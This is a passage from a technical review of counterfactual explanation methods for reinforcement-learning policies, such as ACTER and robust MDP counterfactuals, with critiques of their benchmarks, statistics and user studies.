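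$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p' - (1-q)}{q}\right) \le \tilde p \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{p'}{q}\right).$$

For the sepsis patient, the probability of death on the standard dose is $q = 0.4$, and the probability of survival on the high dose is $p' = 0.8$. The bounds are 0.5 and 1, which are the answers from models A and B.

Such ranges are often too wide to be useful. In the three-outcome example, they run from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues narrow them by assuming both counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the counterfactual probability of the outcome that occurred cannot be lower than its ordinary transition probability, and that of an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot be higher. The three-outcome example then has exact answers of 0.4 and 0.6, and the range for the patient shrinks to 50–80%. A range remains, rather than the single value of 50%,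 because they apply stability only to the transition that occurred, whereas Oberst and Sontag apply it to every transition that might have occurred.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (October 2026), by the same three researchers, also accounts for errors in the transition probabilities. It replaces each probability with a confidence interval, chosen so that all the intervals contain their true values simultaneously with, for example, 90% confidence. Suppose the records show only that 35–45% of patients die on the standard dose and 75–85% survive on the high dose. The paper's formulas then put the probability that the high dose would have saved this patient between 29% and 85%.

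The search for the smallest change uses a recursion with the same kind of change counter as the one by Tsirtsis and colleagues:

$$V(s,t,c) = \max_{a}\ \min_{\tilde P_t}\ \Big\{ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V\big(s',\, t+1,\, c - [a \neq a_t]\big) \Big\},$$

where the last bracket again counts a changed action as 1. For every action, the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities within the bounds, so it would credit the high dose with saving this patient only 29% of the time. It then picks the action that does best under these conditions. The user sets a target for the expected total reward, and the smallest $K$ for which $V(s_0, 0, K)$ reaches the target is the answer.

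At the chosen confidence level, the resulting policy would have reached the target on average, whatever the true causal model is. This guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, a next state that depends only on the current state and action, no hidden confounding, and advance knowledge of which transitions are possible. It also requires counterfactual stability and monotonicity, which no data can confirm.

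The guarantee covers the average reward, so a single counterfactual run may still end badly. $K$ is the smallest number of changes that reaches the target in the worst case, so fewer might have been enough under the true model, particularly if there are few records and the intervals are wide.

### One change to avoid the fire, two to reach the goal

The October 2026 experiments used intervals estimated from 100,000 simulated runs. The table shows the average worst-case reward over 100 recorded runs when almost all actions could be changed. The Gumbel-max method in the last column also allowed for errors in the transition probabilities, but it assumed a single type of causal model.

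| Task | Robust method, exact probabilities | Robust method, estimated probabilities | Gumbel-max, estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, little randomness | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| Grid world, much randomness | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft control | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The robust method was bound to do well on this test because it optimises the worst case, which is what the test measures. The results mainly show how much can depend on the causal model, as on Frozen Lake, where the value fell from 34.6 to −4.8. The 2025 paper also compared average rewards, and those results were more mixed. After one disastrous sepsis run, for example, the Gumbel-max policy earned a higher average reward, though its worst outcome was worse.

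More data narrow the bounds only up to a point. In the less random grid world, the average lower and upper bounds on the value of a fixed policy were 183 and 398 with 10,000 runs, and 241 and 389 with a million. Even with exact transition probabilities, they were 249 and 387. The remaining uncertainty comes from the unknown causal model, so more data can't remove it.

In one grid-world run, the agent walked into a fire. With one change allowed, the method alters the second action so that the agent moves back towards the start. Most counterfactual runs then avoid the fire, but none reaches the goal. With two changes allowed, the method corrects the action that led into the fire, and over 60% of the runs reach the goal. A failure function that only checks for fire would accept the first solution, just as a test that only checks for collisions would accept a car that stops in the middle of the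 motorway without being hit.

Gumbel-max often needed fewer changes than the robust method to reach the same target, especially in the less random grid world and the aircraft task. Its explanations looked simpler, but other compatible causal models would not have supported them. It was also slower, taking an average of 293 seconds to build the counterfactual model in the aircraft task, compared with 10 seconds for the robust method.

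Even carefully computed counterfactuals lose their connection to the recorded run as the alternative moves away from it. Suppose a patient was in shock on day three, but a different dose on day one would have left them stable by day two. The record of day three then gives little information about what would have happened to the stable patient. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, detect this by comparing counterfactual probabilities with ordinary transition probabilities. If the two are the same, the recorded run no longer influences the counterfactual. They restrict the search to alternatives that the run still influences. This can lower the reward, but they still found policies that were optimal or nearly so.

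### Actual causes

The smallest change that prevents a failure is closely related to what philosophers and computer scientists call an actual cause. Informally, a set of actions is an actual cause of a crash if changing all of them, while keeping the other actions the same, would have prevented the crash, and changing only some of them would not. Suppose that in the invented highway run, braking at step 4 avoids the crash, and so does braking at both steps 4 and 5. The action at step 4 is an actual cause, but the two actions together are not, because the change at step 5 is unnecessary.

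A crash can have several actual causes of different sizes. Slowing down at step 1 and moving right at step 2 might also have prevented it, but only together. A search for the fewest changes returns only the braking at step 4, even if the developer would learn more from the pair about how the policy approaches lorries.

To identify an actual cause, the developer must know both the causal model and the noise. A simulator that replays its random numbers correctly provides both, so the developer can test each subset of the changed actions directly. With recorded data alone, the developer knows neither. The October 2026 method therefore requires the improvement to hold on average and for all models compatible with the data, a criterion presented as a robust counterpart to actual causation.

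If a failure involves several agents, the developer may also want to divide the responsibility among them. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows how to use Gumbel-max models when each agent sees only part of the situation. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* splits the effect of one agent's action into the part that comes about through all agents' later actions and the rest. If two self-driving cars collide, this could help show how much of the harm from one car's late braking came from the other car's reaction.

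### Exact methods or evolutionary search

NSGA-II may miss a valid alternative or return one with more changes than necessary. The exact methods avoid both problems, but only for the model they are given.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming with Gumbel-max | Up to K actions in one run | Transition probabilities for a finite set of states | The best expected reward under Gumbel-max |
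| A* search | Up to K actions in one run | A smooth model whose noise can be recovered | The best reward under that model |
| Counterfactual strategies | The policy's action probabilities | Transition probabilities for a finite set of states | The smallest change that meets the limit, if the solver finishes |
| Robust recursion with bounds | Up to K actions in one run | Recorded runs and the list of possible transitions | The target reward on average, at the chosen confidence |
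| ACTER | Any actions in the window | A restartable simulator and a failure function | Nothing about minimality, but it has simulated every alternative it returns |

In the highway example, the main difficulty is the size of the state space. Suppose a developer records the car's lane (one of four) and describes each of the three nearest vehicles by four lanes, ten distances and five relative speeds. That already makes 32 million states, and with five actions there are about five quadrillion combinations of state, action and next state. Most of these are impossible, but estimating the probabilities of the rest from recorded drives would still take an enormous amount of data. ACTER does not need a table of these probabilities because it simulates only the states it reaches. All four exact methods also require a finite set of actions, so a developer would have to divide steering angles or amounts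 of water into steps.

A reward that penalizes only the failure of interest easily gets around Gajcin and Dusparic's objection that the earlier causal methods define failure only as low reward. If the reward is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward is minus the probability of a crash, so a target of −0.1 means avoiding the crash at least 90% of the time.

Their objection that these methods do not offer varied alternatives is stronger. Running the recursion for $K = 1, 2, 3$ shows how much each extra change improves the score, but it won't return a lane change if braking scores slightly better. Kobialka and colleagues' method is an exception because it can generate several policies that differ from one another, using the same kind of determinant as DiCE.

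For a crash that happened in a simulator, the simulator's code is the true causal model, so replaying the random numbers gives a definite answer, and assuming Gumbel-max could only introduce errors. When engineers reconstruct a real car crash in a simulator, the replay relies on one of many causal models that fit the same driving data, so an alternative that works in the replay might not have worked on the road. Bounds over all compatible models would reflect this uncertainty better than a simple yes or no.

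## Testing the methods on failing policies

In 2024, Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on two policies they had trained, one for the highway and one for the farm. Both are deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the return of every available action and pick the one with the highest estimate. The highway policy crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs, and the farm policy let the plant die in 62 of 2,000.

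A policy that crashes in a quarter of its runs has not learned to drive well. Its crashes may be easier to avoid than the rarer crashes of a better policy, so ACTER might do worse on a policy that someone would want to use. Gajcin and Dusparic present the farm test as their test with continuous actions, but a DQN can choose only from a finite list, so the policy must have applied water in fixed amounts. The test is therefore weak evidence about policies with continuous actions.

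### ACTER and five simpler methods

Gajcin and Dusparic compared ACTER with five methods that each pick out one important moment in a run. They extended each method to try random replacements for the action at that moment and keep all those that avoided the failure. HIGHLIGHTS picks the moment with the largest gap in $Q$ values. A second method picks the moment when the policy is most certain, and a third picks the moment when it is least certain. Gajcin and Dusparic measure certainty by how evenly the $Q$ values are spread over the actions. The fourth method picks a local minimum in the reward, and the fifth picks a local maximum in the policy's estimate of how well it is doing.

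| Where the method changes an action | Highway: crashes avoided | Certainty | Proximity | Farm: deaths avoided | Certainty | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the choice matters most (HIGHLIGHTS) | 23% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 92% | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Where the policy is most certain | 15% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 90% | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Where the policy is least certain | 53% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0% | – | – |
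| At a local low point | 20% | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0% | – | – |
| At a local high point | 44% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 21% | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| ACTER | 89% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.14 |

ACTER also returned larger and more varied sets of alternatives. Gajcin and Dusparic had predicted that ACTER would avoid failures with smaller changes and higher certainty than the other methods. Its certainty was higher in the highway task, but its changes were larger in both tasks.

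ACTER's lead in highway crashes avoided is far too large to be due to chance. With 247 crashes, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 85–92% for ACTER and 47–59% for the best simpler method. On the farm, ACTER's lead over HIGHLIGHTS is only five plants, since 92% of 62 is 57. If the two methods were equally good, all five differences would favour the same method one time in sixteen, so the farm results are only weak evidence of a difference between them.

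### One change or three hundred candidates

Each simpler method can change only one action, so its proximity is always 0.20 (one action in five) on the highway and 0.10 (one in ten) on the farm. No valid alternative on the highway can score below 0.20, so under this setup ACTER could at best have tied with the simpler methods there.

The same restriction limits how many crashes the simpler methods can avoid. Each has four replacements to try per crash, while ACTER has about 300 candidates. A fairer baseline would try all 20 lists that change a single action. It would avoid at least 53% of the crashes, because those 20 lists include everything the best simpler method tried.

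It might avoid many more. Since ACTER's highway alternatives changed 1.5 actions on average, at least about half must have changed exactly one. We can't tell how many of the 89% needed anything more elaborate.

Harvesting sooner often saved the plant in the farm task, so an even simpler baseline would be enough there. A developer could replace one action at a time with "harvest", which gives at most ten action lists per failure. If this solved nearly all 62 cases, the farm task would be too easy to show what an evolutionary search adds.

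### Averages over different crashes

The certainty and proximity scores cover only the failures that each method solved. ACTER's highway certainty of 0.85 is an average over about 220 crashes, while the 0.66 for HIGHLIGHTS is an average over about 57. Averages over different sets of crashes can rank the methods wrongly. Suppose one method reaches a certainty of 0.90 on 100 easy crashes and 0.60 on 100 hard ones, for an average of 0.75. A second method that solves only the easy crashes, with a certainty of 0.80, would have a higher average despite doing worse on every crash.

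This bias probably lowers ACTER's score, since the crashes that only ACTER solved are presumably the harder ones. But selecting alternatives for high certainty inflates the score, and the published averages do not show which effect is larger.

Counting each unsolved crash as a certainty of zero allows a comparison of all the methods on the same 247 crashes. ACTER then scores 0.89 × 0.85 = 0.76, the method that changes the least certain action scores 0.40, and HIGHLIGHTS scores 0.15. This scoring is harsh on the simpler methods, because even the original actions might be safe in some other traffic, but it measures how much protection each method offers for a crash picked at random.

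### Zero certainty and a recency of 35

Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER had the best certainty in both tasks. The farm results don't support this, because all the methods with a score are tied at zero.

The zeros are also hard to believe. If a plant died because the policy did not harvest it in time, harvesting it a few days earlier should save it in most kinds of weather. Fixed watering in unexpected rain would probably not lower certainty to zero for all four methods. The literal "for all" formula could do so, but then it should have given very low scores on the highway too. An error in the farm calculation seems more likely, such as a program that did not restore the plant properly before each new run.

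ACTER's farm recency appears as 35, on a scale that ends at 1. The intended value was most likely 0.35, with the decimal point lost, since that is within the possible range. ACTER changed 4.2 of the ten farm actions on average, so recency would be 0.20 if all the changes came as late as possible and 0.64 if they came as early as possible.

Gajcin's August 2025 thesis does not settle either point. It leaves out ACTER, listing it as a paper under review for a 2025 user-modelling conference. The RACCER variants in the thesis reached certainties of 0.25 and 0.28 on the farm simulator, so scores above zero are possible there, at least for changing a decision. Gajcin and Dusparic link to their code, so anyone who can run it could take ten alternatives that harvest earlier, simulate each in 100 new kinds of weather and count the surviving plants.

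### Did the crashes come from uncertain decisions?

On the highway, replacing the least certain action avoided 53% of crashes, and replacing the most certain one avoided 15%. Gajcin and Dusparic infer that uncertain actions caused the crashes. On the farm, replacing the least certain action avoided none of the plant deaths, and replacing the most certain one avoided 90%, so they infer that the plants died because the policy was falsely confident.

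Timing could explain both results. On the highway, successful changes to uncertain actions came on average more than two steps earlier than those to certain actions, and an earlier change helps however confident the policy is. On the farm, according to the recency scores, successful changes came 3.9 steps before the plant's death for HIGHLIGHTS, 2.2 for the most certain action and 1.7 for the local high point. If harvesting helps only once the plant is ripe, a method that picks late steps will do well there. These averages can't prove that timing was the cause, but the experiment didn't control for it.

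It is also unclear what the certainty measure captures. A policy's $Q$ values are close together when it predicts that all the actions will turn out about equally well. This may be a sign of poor training, or the choice may actually make little difference. HIGHLIGHTS looks for a wide gap between $Q$ values, which usually also makes a decision look certain. The two methods had similar success rates in both tasks (23% and 15% in the first, 92% and 90% in the second). The highway result could therefore equally mean that changes helped most where the policy predicted that its choice would matter least.

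*Know your Trajectory* gives some reason to doubt both measures, although it tested them on picking out good runs, not on finding the cause of a crash. The paper ranked runs of the simulated moon landing by importance, using several formulas, and measured the average reward of the top five. When it ranked them by the $Q$ gap alone, the top five averaged 117 and all hit the time limit. Multiplying the gap by the policy's certainty raised the average only to 121, while multiplying the gap by the policy's estimate of how close it was to its goal raised it to 207.

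Even if changing an action prevents a crash, the action need not have been a mistake. A car that turns off the motorway five minutes earlier also avoids the crash. To support the inference, a developer could:

1. Try all 20 single changes for each of the 247 crashes. This takes 4,940 short runs, or about 25 minutes at the speed Gajcin measured.
2. Compare certain and uncertain decisions that lie the same number of steps before the crash. If changes three steps before the crash work equally often for both, uncertainty is not the explanation.
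3. Check whether the policy is just as uncertain in similar traffic when it does not crash.
4. Let a better policy take over whenever the original one is uncertain, and see whether crashes become rarer than when it takes over equally often at random moments.

*Know your Trajectory* already includes a version of the first step. At every state along a run, it replaces the original action with a different one and lets the policy continue from there. For the runs that the $Q$ gap had ranked highest, some of the resulting runs did better than the original. Changing one action at a time, without a sophisticated search, can therefore find improvements that a measure of importance misses.

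### A driving benchmark with equal budgets

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, from October 2026, comes closest to a fair comparison on failing policies. It changes the obstacles on the road and not the car's actions, so its results are not direct evidence about ACTER, but much of its design would also work for testing ACTER.

The experiments used the standard neural controllers of two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 100 crashes on each of 15 kinds of track. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles. The obstacle that the car hit had to stay where it was, which ruled out the trivial remedy of removing it. Three methods received the same budget of 100, 200, 300 or 400 simulation runs:

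- The paper's own method spends a third of its budget on finding a small set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash. It uses the rest to move only those obstacles.
- DeCaF, an earlier method, learns a model of the car's behaviour from safe and failed runs and uses it to guide the search.
- Random search changes the scene at random and returns the closest safe version it finds.

With 400 runs, the paper's method and random search both found a safe scene for every LiteRacer crash, while DeCaF missed some. Success rates therefore could not show whether the paper's method was better than random search, but it changed the scenes less. On crashes that all three methods solved, it found the closest alternatives in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. For one short, narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distances were 0.42 for the paper's method, 0.67 for DeCaF and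 1.03 for random search. In MetaDrive, the harder simulator, the paper's method also had the highest success rate.

The same could be true of ACTER, whose evolutionary search might beat random search only by finding smaller or more reliable changes.

The paper also compared its method for finding the important obstacles with an exhaustive search that tries small sets first. The guided method needed fewer simulation runs in every setting, but the reduction ranged from about 5% to nearly 80%, so an average over all tracks would have hidden the cases where guidance hardly helped. On the MetaDrive curve with 19 obstacles, it took 324 runs instead of 340.

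The benchmark still lacks several things needed to test ACTER. The obstacles are the only source of variation, so a safe scene is safe on every run and there is no certainty to estimate. Each simulator has only one controller, and the results tables have no confidence intervals.

Studies of counterfactual explanations for ordinary prediction models had used different data splits, models and metrics, so their results could not be compared. *CEL* (2026) addresses this with a common benchmark of 18 datasets, 14 methods and shared measures of validity, success rate, closeness and realism. EARL, a library by Gajcin and colleagues, is a smaller counterpart for reinforcement learning, but its published comparison covers only changes to one bike-sharing policy's decisions and leaves out random search.

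### A sounder test

A test of ACTER on the highway could combine the best parts of these designs:

1. Train five policies with different random seeds and collect 50 crashes from each. Check that every crash recurs when the simulator replays it.
2. For a sample of 100 crashes, try all 3,125 lists of actions to find out which crashes were avoidable at all.
3. Give ACTER, random search and a search through the smallest changes the same number of simulated steps. Random search should start from the same slightly altered copies of the failing run, so that any advantage of ACTER comes from its evolutionary steps.
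4. Choose one alternative per crash from each method's results by the same rule, such as the smallest change with an estimated certainty of at least 0.80.
5. Let every run continue for some steps after the window, so that a postponed crash does not count as an avoided one.
6. Simulate the chosen alternatives again in traffic that none of the searches used, with the same 100 configurations for every method. Do the same for the policy's original actions.
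7. Repeat the sixth step with drivers who brake harder or react more slowly, without searching again.

The search through the smallest changes would need only part of its budget to get through the 180 lists with one or two changes, and could use the rest to estimate certainty more precisely.

The results should account for every crash. The exhaustive search, where it has run, shows whether an unsolved crash was unavoidable within the window or the method missed a solution. Unsolved crashes that weren't searched exhaustively remain unexplained, and the test report should include their number. Comparisons of certainty and closeness should use only the crashes that all the methods solved. Success rates should appear beside these comparisons so that a method can't look good by solving only the easy cases.

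Success rates need a paired comparison too. Suppose ACTER avoids 220 of 247 crashes and random search avoids 214. The comparison depends on the crashes that only one method avoids. If ACTER alone avoids ten and random search alone avoids four, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 18% of the time between equally good methods. Avoiding six more crashes would then be poor evidence that evolution helps.

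The confidence intervals must also reflect the number of policies, because crashes of the same policy tend to resemble each other. If ACTER's success rates on five policies were 95%, 92%, 90%, 86% and 82%, the average would again be 89%. But the 95% confidence interval for the average across policies of this kind would run from about 83% to 95%, considerably wider than if the 247 crashes were treated as independent. Gajcin and Dusparic trained only one policy per task, so their results can't be used to estimate how much success rates vary between policies trained on the same task.

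A hundred fresh runs per alternative are enough here, because the errors largely cancel out over 200 crashes, leaving an error of about 0.003 in the average. At the speed Gajcin measured, with ten simulations per candidate during the search, the whole test would take about a day on ten processors. The searches take up most of that time, so testing the chosen alternatives under altered traffic adds little time.

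## Whether the explanations help users and developers

For the 2024 ACTER paper, Gajcin and Dusparic ran an online study to test whether counterfactual sequences help people understand crashes. They recruited 60 paid participants from English-speaking countries through Prolific and divided them into two groups. Both groups first saw ten highway crashes with explanations generated by ACTER. Every explanation identified the action to change, and the only difference was that one group's explanations also included the replacement action.

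All participants then saw new crashes without explanations, and had to pick which action to change and what the car should have done instead. Gajcin and Dusparic chose crashes that only one alternative would have avoided. They prepared ten crashes but dropped one because of a display error.

| | Saw the action and its replacement | Saw only the action |
|---|---|---|
| Found the responsible action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
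| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

These percentages fit two groups of 30, each giving 270 answers to each question. In that case, the first group would have found the action 115 times and corrected the failure 46 times, and the second would have done so 114 and 50 times. Seeing the replacements made no visible difference, even to choosing a replacement, although Gajcin and Dusparic had predicted that full counterfactuals would help.

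### Higher ratings without better answers

Participants also rated their explanations from 1 to 5. The group that saw the replacements gave higher ratings on every question. Gajcin and Dusparic published one-sided p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if the explanations were in fact equally good. The usual two-sided test also allows for a difference in the other direction, which roughly doubles the p-value:

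| Rating | One-sided p | Two-sided p (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Confidence in understanding the agent | 0.034 | 0.07 |
| Useful | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Actionable | 0.047 | 0.09 |
| Satisfying | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| Reliable | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Trustworthy | 0.112 | 0.22 |
| Complete | 0.248 | 0.50 |

Four ratings pass the 5% threshold with one-sided tests, but only one does with two-sided tests. With eight ratings, some may pass by chance, and none passes after a common correction that divides the threshold by eight. The result for "detailed" is unsurprising, since one group's explanations contained more detail.

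Gajcin and Dusparic worry that people might rely on a system they don't understand, because the first group was more confident without being more accurate. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin, because participants rated their confidence in understanding the agent, while the test measured whether they could avoid crashes. Asking participants how sure they were of each answer would show whether the confident answers were more often wrong.

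### What the study could have detected

With two groups of 30 and nine questions each, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is at least 8 percentage points for finding the action and 6 for correcting the failure. The study could therefore easily have missed a benefit of 5 points. It would have detected a 12-point benefit in finding the action at most about 80% of the time.

The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind helped. If participants had to choose among all five steps in the window, they would find the action 20% of the time by guessing. They did better than that, but ordinary driving experience may be the reason.

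The test also differs from a developer's work because it measured whether explanations of ten crashes helped people with other crashes, whereas a developer normally has an explanation of the crash in question. Gajcin and Dusparic chose crashes with a single remedy, so the test left out one of ACTER's main features, the choice between several alternatives. They suspect that following a chain of states and actions was too complex for non-experts, and leave a study with reinforcement-learning experts for future work.

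### Predicting what a policy will do

The 2023 RACCER study tested whether people could predict a policy's next action in the grid world with the dragon. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Of these, 63 saw counterfactual states from RACCER's tree search and 58 saw states from the generative method GANterfactual-RL. For each of two agents, participants saw ten states with explanations and then predicted the agent's action in ten others without explanations.

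The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the other group 70.94% (one-sided p = 0.0185), a difference of about one more correct answer in twenty.

One of the two agents walked around walls to keep costs down, and the other chopped through them to save time. When Gajcin and Dusparic asked which agent suited a given priority, the RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Participants could often predict single actions but had apparently learned little about how the agents' strategies differed.

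*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) used the same grid world to test semifactual explanations, which describe changes that would not have altered the policy's decision ("even if the wall had not been there, the agent would have moved up"). The study divided 90 people into three groups. Those who saw explanations from the two new algorithms predicted 77.58% and 75.00% of actions correctly, against 68.62% for a method borrowed from supervised learning. The largest gap was nine points, bigger than in the RACCER study, but it was not statistically significant. Groups of about 30 are too small to reliably detect differences of this size.

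The RACCER and ACTER results are compatible because the tasks require different knowledge. To predict a policy's next action, a user needs some idea of how the policy tends to behave. Finding a way to avoid a crash mainly requires an understanding of traffic, so a good driver could do it without knowing anything about the policy.

### Showing what the agent expected

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues found a larger benefit in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which explained the policy and did include a group without explanations. They trained agents to make coffee in a simulated kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent failed or took a detour. Seventy people without AI expertise watched videos of the agents and saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how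 the kitchen would have had to look for the agent to act correctly.

The pictures came from a reverse world model, a neural network that predicts the previous state from an action and the state that follows it. Participants had to pick the right object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. Those who saw the pictures were right in 64.86% of cases, and the others in 26.52%. Both groups took about the same time.

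Some of this advantage comes from the design of the task. If the generated picture shows a stove where the snapshot shows an empty floor, the difference between them is nearly the answer. Singh and colleagues also trained the agents in kitchens that never changed, so that any change would disrupt their behavior. The cause may be harder to see when a driving policy crashes because it misjudges closing speeds. Still, the study shows that non-experts can diagnose a failure when the explanation shows what the policy relied on.

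### Confidence, accuracy and bad outcomes

Gajcin and Dusparic cite earlier work as evidence that counterfactuals create false confidence, but its results differ from theirs. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023), 177 people studied an app that decided either whether someone was over the drink-drive limit or whether a chemical was safe to handle. They saw 16 decisions with explanations, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

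One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that a man would have been over the alcohol limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. The other group read causal explanations, for example that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach. People found the counterfactuals more helpful, but the two groups were equally accurate and confident.

In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals made more accurate decisions overall, though the effect was small. The advantage came from cases with good outcomes, where the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe. For bad outcomes, the causal explanations led to better decisions. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations work better when they mention the bad outcome, which a counterfactual does when the driver was under the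 limit but not when the driver was over it.

ACTER explains only bad outcomes. If the finding carries over, people may learn more from "the car crashed because it accelerated at step 4" than from "the car would not have crashed if it had braked at step 4". Whether it carries over is far from certain, because deciding whether to drive after drinking is very different from studying a sequence of manoeuvres. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same information in different words.

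In two further experiments, the app was always wrong. People judging drink-driving largely ignored its past decisions and relied on their own knowledge. Their answers matched the app's only 42–43% of the time, but they were more confident than people judging chemicals. Something similar could happen on the simulated highway, where participants may expect the policy to drive as a person would.

*How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) is a thesis with 13 experiments and 2,756 participants. Two of the experiments compared counterfactuals about the past with prefactuals about the future, the same distinction as between RACCER-Rewind and RACCER-Advance. Both helped people equally to understand a mock decision app, but accuracy differed between reasoning from causes to effects and reasoning from effects to causes. Predicting a policy's action is closer to the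 first kind of reasoning and diagnosing a crash is closer to the second, which is another reason not to compare the RACCER and ACTER scores directly.

Five of Dai's experiments concerned risky choices. When an AI system proposed an unusual option, a counterfactual explanation led people to switch to it. Such persuasion can be a problem if the alternative worked only by luck, so an explanation should also state how likely the alternative is to work.

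### Why the policy did something else

Gajcin objects that outcome explanations in general show what would have worked, but not why the policy chose something else. This is the main objection to ACTER as an explanation of a policy, and it is hard to answer because ACTER uses the policy only to get the failing run's actions. Its search then uses only the simulator and the definition of failure.

If two policies take the same five actions in the same traffic for different reasons, the search has the same inputs for both, so its explanations can't distinguish them. The same would be true if a human driver had chosen the five actions or they had been chosen at random. If the policy chooses the actions that follow the first change, the result depends on the policy, but only on how it reacts to that change.

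A defender of ACTER can reply that the alternatives show which decisions to inspect. If braking at step 4 would have prevented the crash, the developer can examine that decision with other tools:

- Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, find the connected set of similar states in which a policy keeps the same action, and the smallest changes to the state that alter it. If the policy also accelerates in all similar states, the crash probably reflects a habit. If a tiny change makes it brake, the decision was probably erratic.
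- Saulières describes a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl that trains a separate model for each type of reward to predict its influence. Such a method could show that the policy expected to gain more from speed than it stood to lose in a collision.
- *D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's choice by bad experiences logged during its training. A policy might avoid braking, for example, because cars had often hit it from behind when it braked.

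*D'BEAST* also shows how to test whether such an explanation is about the policy. One test removes the experiences that supposedly explain the decision and checks whether the agent now chooses the alternative. Another removes the same number of unrelated bad experiences, which should leave the decision unchanged. A third lets the agent keep driving after the changed decision to see whether its driving differs.

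The reply works only if ACTER points to the right decisions, which is doubtful. In the invented highway run, the developer could avoid the crash by changing the action at step 1, 4 or 5, and so can rule out only two of the five steps. ACTER's preference for late changes may also draw attention away from an early mistake.

A developer could measure how well ACTER's explanations locate a fault by planting a known one, for example by making every lorry appear ten metres further away than it is. The fault has affected a decision wherever the faulty policy and the original choose different actions in the same state. The developer then counts how often the actions ACTER changes include an affected one, and does the same for the steps HIGHLIGHTS selects and for steps picked at random. The comparison has to allow for how many steps each method picks. If the fault affected one of five actions, one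 random pick would find it 20% of the time and two would find it 40% of the time.

Some newer work evaluates explanations with tasks closer to a developer's. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asks users to identify faults in an agent, and compares a tool for querying the agent's behaviour with fixed video summaries from HIGHLIGHTS. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes judging explanation methods by the repairs they make possible. That would be a good standard for ACTER too, because a developer can repair a policy only by finding a cause that lies in the policy or its training. Finding such a cause is likely to be harder outside research settings. In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues wrote that researchers had so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments.

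### Patterns across many failures

Comparing several explanations can reveal a recurring mistake that a single explanation would not. In the farm task, ACTER's alternatives often saved the plant by harvesting sooner, which suggests that the policy tends to wait too long. It may have learned to wait because the agent earns a reward each time the plant reaches a new growth stage, as well as for harvesting a ripe plant. The developer could test this by removing the growth rewards, training a new policy and checking whether fewer plants die.

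Patterns can also mislead. Suppose braking two steps earlier would have prevented 150 of 220 highway crashes. This may show only that slowing down prevents most collisions, whatever the policy did wrong. To find out whether the policy brakes too late, the developer has to compare the crashes with safe runs. If the policy usually brakes 30 metres behind a slower vehicle but waited until it was 15 metres behind in most of the crashes, the developer then has to find out what was different about those situations.

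The search also affects the pattern, because ACTER favours few and late changes. These will dominate the counts even if earlier changes would have worked just as well. Testing every change to a single action in every crash avoids this bias. The developer should also look for patterns in one half of the crashes and check them in the other half, because some pattern will appear by chance if the developer groups the crashes in enough ways.

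### Using counterfactual runs to retrain the policy

Gajcin and Dusparic also leave using ACTER to improve policies to future work. The simplest approach would be to train the policy to copy the successful alternative, for instance to brake in the state at step 4. But that alternative was identified in hindsight and may have worked only because of what other drivers did next, which the policy could not observe when it chose its action.

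Suppose the policy's original actions led to a crash through bad luck but would avoid one in 70% of new traffic. Braking at the last step (c1) would have avoided this crash but works in only 55% of new traffic. A policy that learned to copy c1 would therefore crash more often. The developer should train the policy to copy an alternative only if its certainty is clearly higher than that of the original actions.

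The developer can also start more training runs from the beginning of the window, so that the policy trains in the situations where it tends to fail. This requires only the saved state, not an explanation. Too much training in dangerous traffic could make the policy overcautious elsewhere, so the developer also has to check the retrained policy on ordinary new runs.

Two papers from November 2026 use counterfactual runs to improve an agent's behaviour directly. Neither tests explanations, but both address how to tell a bad choice from bad luck.

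### Failures that no action could have prevented

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, propose a method for robots that push and grasp objects. After a failed attempt, a model infers the physical situation $\xi$ from what happened, including the objects' mass and friction and any chance disturbance. It then compares other action sequences with the executed one, $a^F$, in that same situation. The regret is

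$$\mathcal{R} = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,J(\xi,a) - J(\xi,a^F)\,\big],$$

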